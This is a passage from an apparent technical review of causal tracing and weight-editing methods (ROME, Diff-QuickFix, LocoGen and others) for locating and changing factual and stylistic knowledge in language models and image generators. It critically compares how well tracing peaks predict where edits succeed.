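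This applies especially to the residual blocks. In the standard software for Stable Diffusion, whose layer names Basu and colleagues list, a residual block returns its input plus whatever it adds. Restoring that output is like restoring a whole hidden state instead of one module's contribution, so it is unsurprising that this can bring back a vase. Replacing all of a layer's output also often spoils unrelated parts of the picture. For this reason, *ActErase* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image generators, replaces only selected parts of the output.

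Denoising adds a further complication because the restoration happens at every step, whereas GPT-2 XL produces its answer in one pass. Halfway through the clean run, the unfinished image already shows a vase. The published formulas don't specify whether the saved values come from that run's own sequence of images. If they do, a restored layer carries information about the vase from the unfinished image as well as what the layer computed from the caption.

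In one additional test that fits this reading, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and the right object still appeared. They conclude that some activations act as signatures of an attribute and can bypass the caption. But we would also expect this result if the restored values contained a partly finished picture. Restoring a layer only at the first step, when the image is still random in both runs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

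Restoring any one cross-attention layer had little effect, except for the one in the mid-block. This surprised the researchers because the caption enters the UNet through these layers. However, restoring one layer leaves 15 others supplying corrupted information, much as the corrupted picture keeps entering BLIP at every layer, so the layers could have a strong effect together.

### One state in the text encoder

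Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, and processes text from left to right like GPT-2. The researchers restored single token states in this encoder, so the comparison with language models is closer. For all four attributes, the right picture came back only when they restored the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". Basu and colleagues found the same result in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP text encoder.

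The token is the same as in GPT-2 XL, but the layer and type of module differ. One likely reason is that the UNet uses the final vectors of all the caption's tokens, whereas GPT-2 XL's prediction depends on only one final vector. Restoring a state in the first block allows information about the artist's name to reach every later token, while restoring one near the top repairs only one of the vectors that the UNet receives.

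The result also doesn't rule out a role for the MLPs, because Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time, and restoring a single MLP had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL either. The first self-attention output at "Gogh" may contain little more than a clean copy of the name, which later layers process.

Basu and colleagues used this state to edit the model with a method they call Diff-QuickFix. It changes only $W_{out}$, the last matrix of the first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, let $k$ be the vector that enters this matrix at the end of "Van Gogh", and let $v$ be the output that the original matrix $W'$ gives for the substitute, "painting". The new matrix minimizes

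$$|W_{out}k - v|^2 + \lambda\,|W_{out} - W'|^2$$

summed over all such pairs in the first term. The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The problem has an exact solution, which for a single pair is

$$W_{out} = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + |k|^2}$$

For input $k$, the output moves a fraction $|k|^2/(\lambda+|k|^2)$ of the way to $v$. Inputs at right angles to $k$ give the same output as before. The calculation takes less than a second and is about a thousand times faster than methods that retrain the UNet.

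The edits mostly worked. For outdated facts, such as who the British monarch is, the average CLIP-Score with the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the right answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the score with the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Scores for related but unedited concepts stayed about the same. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers failed to produce the intended change.

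The failures suggest that the edit breaks the link between a name and a picture but leaves the model able to draw the picture. After the researchers removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it. After they redirected "Eiffel Tower" to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts remain in the UNet and that a well-chosen prompt might still elicit them.

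### SD-XL and DeepFloyd

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the traces on Stable Diffusion 2.1, OpenJourney (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion), SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They did not find the single text-encoder state in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, and they suggest that it arises only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder and no other.

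SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders, so restoring a state in one may leave the other's output corrupted. Restoring that state could then fail to repair the picture even if the state is as important as before within its own encoder. DeepFloyd uses T5, which processes text in both directions, so information about the subject needn't collect at its last token.

In the UNets, many layers passed the threshold in the Stable Diffusion models, but only about 5% did in SD-XL, and DeepFloyd had no strong ones at all. The researchers present this as a failure of causal tracing to localize knowledge. For SD-XL this is odd, since 5% of the layers is a much narrower location than the one in Stable Diffusion. (The main text calls SD-XL's pattern "extremely sparse" and the appendix calls it "slightly sparse".)

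A small share of causal layers also needn't mean that the knowledge is more concentrated. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, compared with 16 in Stable Diffusion, so each layer may contribute too little to reach the threshold. Restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did with MLPs, would test this for SD-XL and might also reveal an effect in DeepFloyd.

### Giving a few layers a different caption

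The 2024 study proposes LocoGen, another method that needs no noise and examines only the cross-attention layers. Most of these layers receive the original caption, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh". A few adjacent layers receive a second caption, such as "a painting", that leaves out or changes the attribute being studied. If the style disappears from the image, those layers control it. For a UNet with $M$ cross-attention layers, there are $M-m+1$ windows of $m$ adjacent layers to try. The researchers look for the smallest $m$ at which some window changes the attribute enough.

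| Model | Cross-attention layers | Window size | Style starts at | Objects start at | Facts start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 2 or 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 3 | varies | varies | varies |

The paper gives conflicting window sizes for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. In DeepFloyd, the window's location depends on the prompt. It starts at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president.

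Basu and colleagues say that LocoGen measures direct effects where causal tracing measures indirect ones, though in Pearl's terms LocoGen measures a path-specific effect through the chosen layers. It can't find knowledge in self-attention layers or residual blocks, because it never changes their input directly. The two methods measure different things, so causal tracing can find that cross-attention matters little and LocoGen can find a few decisive cross-attention layers without contradiction. When withholding the artist's name from two layers removes a style from a picture, this shows that the model needs the name there, but not that those two layers could restore the style while the other 14 receive noise.

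To check LocoGen on the four models other than DeepFloyd, five people rated 132 pairs of pictures on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5. The researchers report success in 92.58% of ratings, counting any rating above 1 as a success. With a stricter threshold of at least 4, the share was 87% for facts, 62% for objects and 38% for style. A closed-form edit of the layers that LocoGen found also worked on these four models, but produced meaningless pictures on DeepFloyd.

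In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) studied words that appear inside pictures, using captions such as "A sign that says" followed by a word. This let them check which word appeared with software that reads text from images. They ran the model on a caption with a different word, saved what each attention layer computed from the text, and inserted it one layer at a time into the original run. Three of SD-XL's 70 layers had a strong effect, as did one of DeepFloyd's 22. DeepFloyd can therefore have a narrow location for one kind of content, even though the locations for style and facts vary with the prompt.

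Changing the caption can only locate the effects of things the caption mentions. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied details the caption leaves unspecified, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person". They trained probes to predict these details from each layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Adjusting two to four of the self-attention layers where the probes did best changed the details in the generated images, and a measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087.

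### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image, replace the UNet with a transformer. In these three models, text and image tokens share one attention operation, called joint attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in FLUX.1, describes blocks where text and image have separate weights and interact only through joint attention. The caption's vectors therefore change from layer to layer, whereas a UNet receives the same caption vectors throughout.

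This makes LocoGen hard to apply, because a second caption's original vectors are the wrong input for a later layer. Staniszewski and colleagues avoid the problem by saving what each layer computes while the model processes the second caption. In Stable Diffusion 3, one of the 24 attention layers stood out. Replacing its text values lowered the match with the original word from 0.54 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means all the letters match. The match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.33, so the replacement was better at removing the old word than at writing the new one.

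Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how strongly the tokens that name a concept influence the image tokens through attention in each block. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral caption, such as one with "a character" in place of "the Batman". In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, doing this in four blocks was enough to remove the recognizable styles of about 80% of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12 blocks. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrower range of blocks in SANA than in PixArt-α. In FLUX, famous people, places and copyrighted characters depended on fewer blocks than animals did.

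Neither of these studies adds noise to word embeddings. According to Zaleska and colleagues, the most common way to localize knowledge in text-to-image models is to give selected layers a different prompt. Noise-based tracing seems to have become less common for image generators, although S and colleagues used it on vision encoders in 2026.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why the original token-by-token design might be difficult to carry over. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a vision-language model that takes its input as a conversation, so the software places the caption inside a chat template, which puts five fixed tokens after the caption. At first, these tokens carry little information about the caption. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture almost unchanged.

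These five template tokens become important inside the image transformer. Li and colleagues gave the prompt "An apple" to a version of the model that can produce a picture in very few steps, and ran only one step to avoid the complications of restoring a layer many times. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the caption, the apple remained. When they stopped them from attending to the image tokens, the apple disappeared within the first two blocks. They conclude that the first block writes the object into the image tokens, the template tokens pick it up from there in the second block, and later blocks rely on the template tokens to maintain it.

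They also copied attention heads' internal values from a run on "A banana" into the run on "An apple". Copying the values of about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that attend least to the caption, was enough to turn the apple into a banana. Among these, the heads in the first ten of the 60 blocks were enough on their own, while those in the middle forty blocks changed almost nothing. Restoring states only at the word "apple" could miss much of this process, because the information that keeps the apple in the picture soon moves to tokens unrelated to apples.

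## Does a tracing peak show where a fact is stored or where to edit it?

The edits to Stable Diffusion's text encoder follow a 2022 example. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL to the middle-layer MLPs, then rewrote the weights of one of those MLPs to see whether the model's answer would change. Causal tracing doesn't change any parameters, so they used this edit to test whether the facts are stored where the trace peaks.

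### How ROME writes a new fact

Their method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second matrix of one MLP, called $W$ here. It treats $W$ as a memory that turns a key (the vector entering the matrix) into a value (the vector leaving it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter takes three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the vectors that enter $W$ at the last subject token. The average is the key, $k_*$.
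2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark stays a tower.
3. Replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that summarizes which keys occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

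$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is close to zero for keys unrelated to the Space Needle, so most other facts should survive.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model give the new answers, but for similar subjects the true answer was then more probable only 40.4% of the time.

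Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at other layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to paraphrases around layer 18, near the MLP peak in the traces. They took this as confirmation that the traces had located the stored facts.

But none of the three steps depends on where the old fact is stored. Gradient descent tunes $v_*$ against the output of the whole network, so it can make the new value strong enough to outweigh whatever the other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can deliver an answer, but doesn't show that the layer stored the old one.

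### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

If edits work because they hit the place where a fact is stored, they should work better at layers where that fact has a strong trace. Hase and colleagues tested this on their 652 facts in GPT-J. The five-layer traces described earlier gave them one tracing effect per layer for each fact. Then they used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They scored an edit by how far it moved the new answer towards certainty:

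$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o_{\text{new}}] - P[o_{\text{new}}]}{1 - P[o_{\text{new}}]}$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at other layers changed them easily.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

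The 94.7% is less informative than it seems. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the layer variable's predictive power must therefore come from separating layer 28 from the other eight. Because so many scores were near the maximum, no measure could have predicted much of the remaining variation.

Scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test because they leave more room for differences. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in these scores, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. So the layer explains far less than in the headline result, but tracing still adds very little. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for effects measured only at the last subject token, and for a method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

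Once the regression includes the layer as a variable, it tests only whether a fact's own trace is informative beyond what is true of that layer on average. Meng and colleagues chose their layer using a trace averaged over 1,000 facts, which could still help identify a good region for editing even if individual traces are useless.

### Five ways to edit a fact

Installing a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with a trace, so Hase and colleagues added four other editing problems and three other editing methods. The methods were MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning either one layer or five, with a cap on how far each weight can move. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

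| Editing problem | Goal | Variance explained by the layer alone, across methods | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | make "Sweden" more likely | 67.7% to 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 6.7% to 75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 64.3% to 92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 38.3% to 90.5% | 1.1 points |
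| Fact Forcing | make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the subject | 34.5% to 69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact Erasure is the most surprising row. One would expect it to help to know where a fact is before trying to remove it.

Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it is the type of edit most like causal tracing. Both start from a noised subject and try to recover the right answer, Fact Forcing by changing weights and causal tracing by restoring hidden states. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance in edit success, and it added 2.7 or 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer. With ROME, it added only 0.3 points. Fact Amplification has the same goal without the noise, so Hase and colleagues attribute the link between tracing and edit success to the noised input. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early to middle layer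 worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace.

Hase and colleagues considered whether most facts are spread over so many layers that an edit at any layer would hit part of them. To check, they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of edit layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%. Their criterion for selecting these facts can miss some that depend on a single MLP, but they found no sign that a more concentrated trace is a better guide to where to edit.

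### Why an edit can work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing identifies which states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can override those of five or ten others, whether it comes before or after them. They summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

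They find this puzzling because a layer depends on getting the right input from the layers below. They cite work on BERT by Zhao and colleagues to show that layers can't be rearranged at will. Meng and colleagues had cited the same work for nearly the opposite point. The two readings are compatible if swapping neighbouring layers is harmless and larger rearrangements are not.

An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, fits the idea that an edit overrides the stored fact. They compared the running sum after each layer of GPT-2 XL with the vectors of all words in the vocabulary to see which words ranked highest. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first hint of South Africa was "Cape", which entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at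 layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. However, this is only one fact, and an answer that gradient descent has made very strong may surface early wherever it is inserted.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a paper about removing facts from models, offers a different explanation for the mismatch. It distinguishes components that look up a subject's properties from components that later extract the answer. In its comparison, the layers that causal tracing selected covered a higher proportion of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. On this account, tracing mostly locates components that are poor targets for a lasting edit. The comparison's reliability depends on how accurately the researchers divided the components into lookup and extraction.

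These findings most weaken the 2022 claim that successful edits confirm where facts are stored. If edits succeed at nearly every layer, success at layer 18 doesn't show that a fact is stored there rather than at another layer. Wang and Veitch (2025) make the general point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using an example in which the evidence from edits looked strong. They searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model.

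The tracing results still hold. Restoring states at the last subject token recovered the answer, and restoring MLP outputs there did so better than restoring attention outputs. Hase and colleagues accept this, and note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Their results even favour another part of the 2022 hypothesis, the conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. But that conjecture already weakened the editing argument, because if every middle layer could store a new fact, storing one at layer 18 doesn't show where training put the old one.

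### Did the edit change a fact or a phrase?

Another objection is that ROME may not edit knowledge at all. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticize the view that MLPs store facts as a key-value memory. They tested whether an edited model could state the new fact in reverse and recognize synonyms.

After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when completing a sentence about Ottawa. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Across the test sets, the edits succeeded in at least 96% of cases, but scores were much lower on reversed statements and synonyms.

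The edit does not carry over to the reversed prompt because ROME changes what the MLP outputs for the key of "Canada", and a prompt that starts with "Ottawa" and stops before "Canada" never produces that key. This failure is a fair objection to calling the result an edit of knowledge, but it is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored. The synonym failure is more informative because it suggests that the key belongs to a particular wording rather than to the thing it names.

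Niu and colleagues also applied tracing and editing to grammar. They edited the model to predict "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers", and the error spread to other sentences about authors but not to sentences about pilots. When they traced grammar prompts, the early and late sites weren't distinct, and they report that many factual traces don't show the two sites either. They conclude that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but don't amount to knowledge.

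Editing also works on grammar, which is a good reason not to treat a successful edit as a sign of factual storage. The conclusion about knowledge depends more on how one defines the word. If knowing a fact only means completing the sentence correctly, a pattern tied to wording can be enough. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the traces, but reject their suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They think the edits fall short because editing doesn't account for attention and the rest of the circuit.

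### What the traces show when predictions are sorted

Comparing kinds of prediction is a better test than editing of whether the early site is involved in memory. If it is, the peak should appear when a prediction relies on recalling a fact and disappear when it doesn't.

Saynova and colleagues found roughly this in 2024. Memorised facts had a clear peak at the early site, while guesses and shortcuts did not. They also traced a fourth kind of prompt, taken from Wikipedia sentences that begin with a subject but whose next word is not a name or a number. For these prompts, the MLPs at the last subject token had no special importance, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. The late peak was much smaller for memorised facts. Traces of Llama 2 7B and 13B led to the same conclusions.

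Averaging over a mixed sample hides these differences, but a small neural network could often detect them in individual traces. Given only the tracing effects at three tokens, it classified prompts into the four kinds with 72% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

A test without noise gave results consistent with this. Saynova and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject, nine layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 80% for memorised facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for the Wikipedia sentences.

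The sample of memorised facts is narrow, however. Its 1,322 prompts for GPT-2 XL rephrase just 191 facts, and the results varied with how probable the model's answer was. The shortcut prompts also use invented people, so they differ from the memorised-fact prompts in more than whether the model has memorised the answer.

Still, this supports the 2022 hypothesis more directly than the edits did. It also reveals a weakness in the comparison with editing. Hase and colleagues kept every fact that GPT-J completed correctly, so their 652 facts probably include guesses and shortcuts, where there may be no stored fact to find. Repeating their regression on only memorised facts would be a fairer test.

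### Does tracing help to choose a layer in practice?

Many researchers still choose edit layers by tracing, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* did for MEMIT. The most thorough recent test is *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026). They edited facts at every layer of three models using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and compared several ways to pick one layer for all facts.

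One alternative to tracing, their own, uses gradients. For each layer $L$ with weights $\theta_L$, it computes

$$\phi_L = \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's prediction error on the given answer. The score is high if small changes to the layer's weights strongly affect both answers in similar ways. The layer with the highest total over a small set of facts wins, after the removal of layers with extreme scores.

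The table shows percentage accuracy on zsRE, a standard question-answering dataset. The random column averages accuracy over three randomly chosen layers. The last column gives the accuracy of each row's best layer, chosen in hindsight.

| Model and test | Random layers | Chosen by tracing | Chosen by gradients | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | 85.4 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
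| GPT-2 XL, paraphrase | 59.2 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 88.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, edited prompt | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, paraphrase | 81.2 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemma3-12B, edited prompt | 82.0 | 85.8 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, paraphrase | 76.9 | 70.4 | 88.0 | 92.9 |

So an average trace contains some useful information, at least in GPT-2 XL, where the best layers for the edited prompt lay between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, well inside the range of the MLP peak. The best layer varied from 4 to 19 in LLaMA2-7B and from 13 to 35 in Gemma3-12B, partly because many layers worked about equally well. In Gemma3-12B, editing random layers gave better results on paraphrases than editing the traced layer.

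Even the agreement in GPT-2 XL is only modest evidence about storage. A middle layer may be a good place to edit because the model has combined the tokens of the subject's name by then, and attention has not yet moved that information to later tokens. Edits there would then work well regardless of where the original fact was stored.

Tracing can also be slow. Datta and colleagues found that it could take as long as trying an edit at every layer, while the gradient method was 30 to 60 times faster. Park and Jo compared traces with edits at successive groups of four layers in their diffusion models. The trace and edit results varied similarly across layers in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but matched less well in Dream. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them. *Circuit-Diff* likewise backed up its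 traced range by editing the same 1,000 facts in eight candidate ranges.

In a model that handles images as well as text, using tracing to choose which layers to edit made little difference on the usual measures. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing the layers chosen by tracing scored less than half a point higher than editing the last three layers on reliability, generality and locality. It scored about four points higher on a finer test of generality, but more than two points lower on the matching test of locality.

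The tracing peak can also move when the stored fact presumably has not. *Moir* (2026), which uses tracing to choose edit layers in six models, reports that the peak in Qwen3 shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning seems unlikely to have moved the model's facts six layers up. The peak also varies with the form of the prompt. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), traces for a rule's formula or description peaked in earlier layers than traces for an instance of the same rule.

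In the clearest case, Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with different wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with the same three words, and GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so every hidden state and MLP output at those words is identical in the clean runs. If both peaks are at the subject, the difference cannot reflect where the model stores the fact. It must come from the random noise or from how the model uses the restored outputs when processing the later words.
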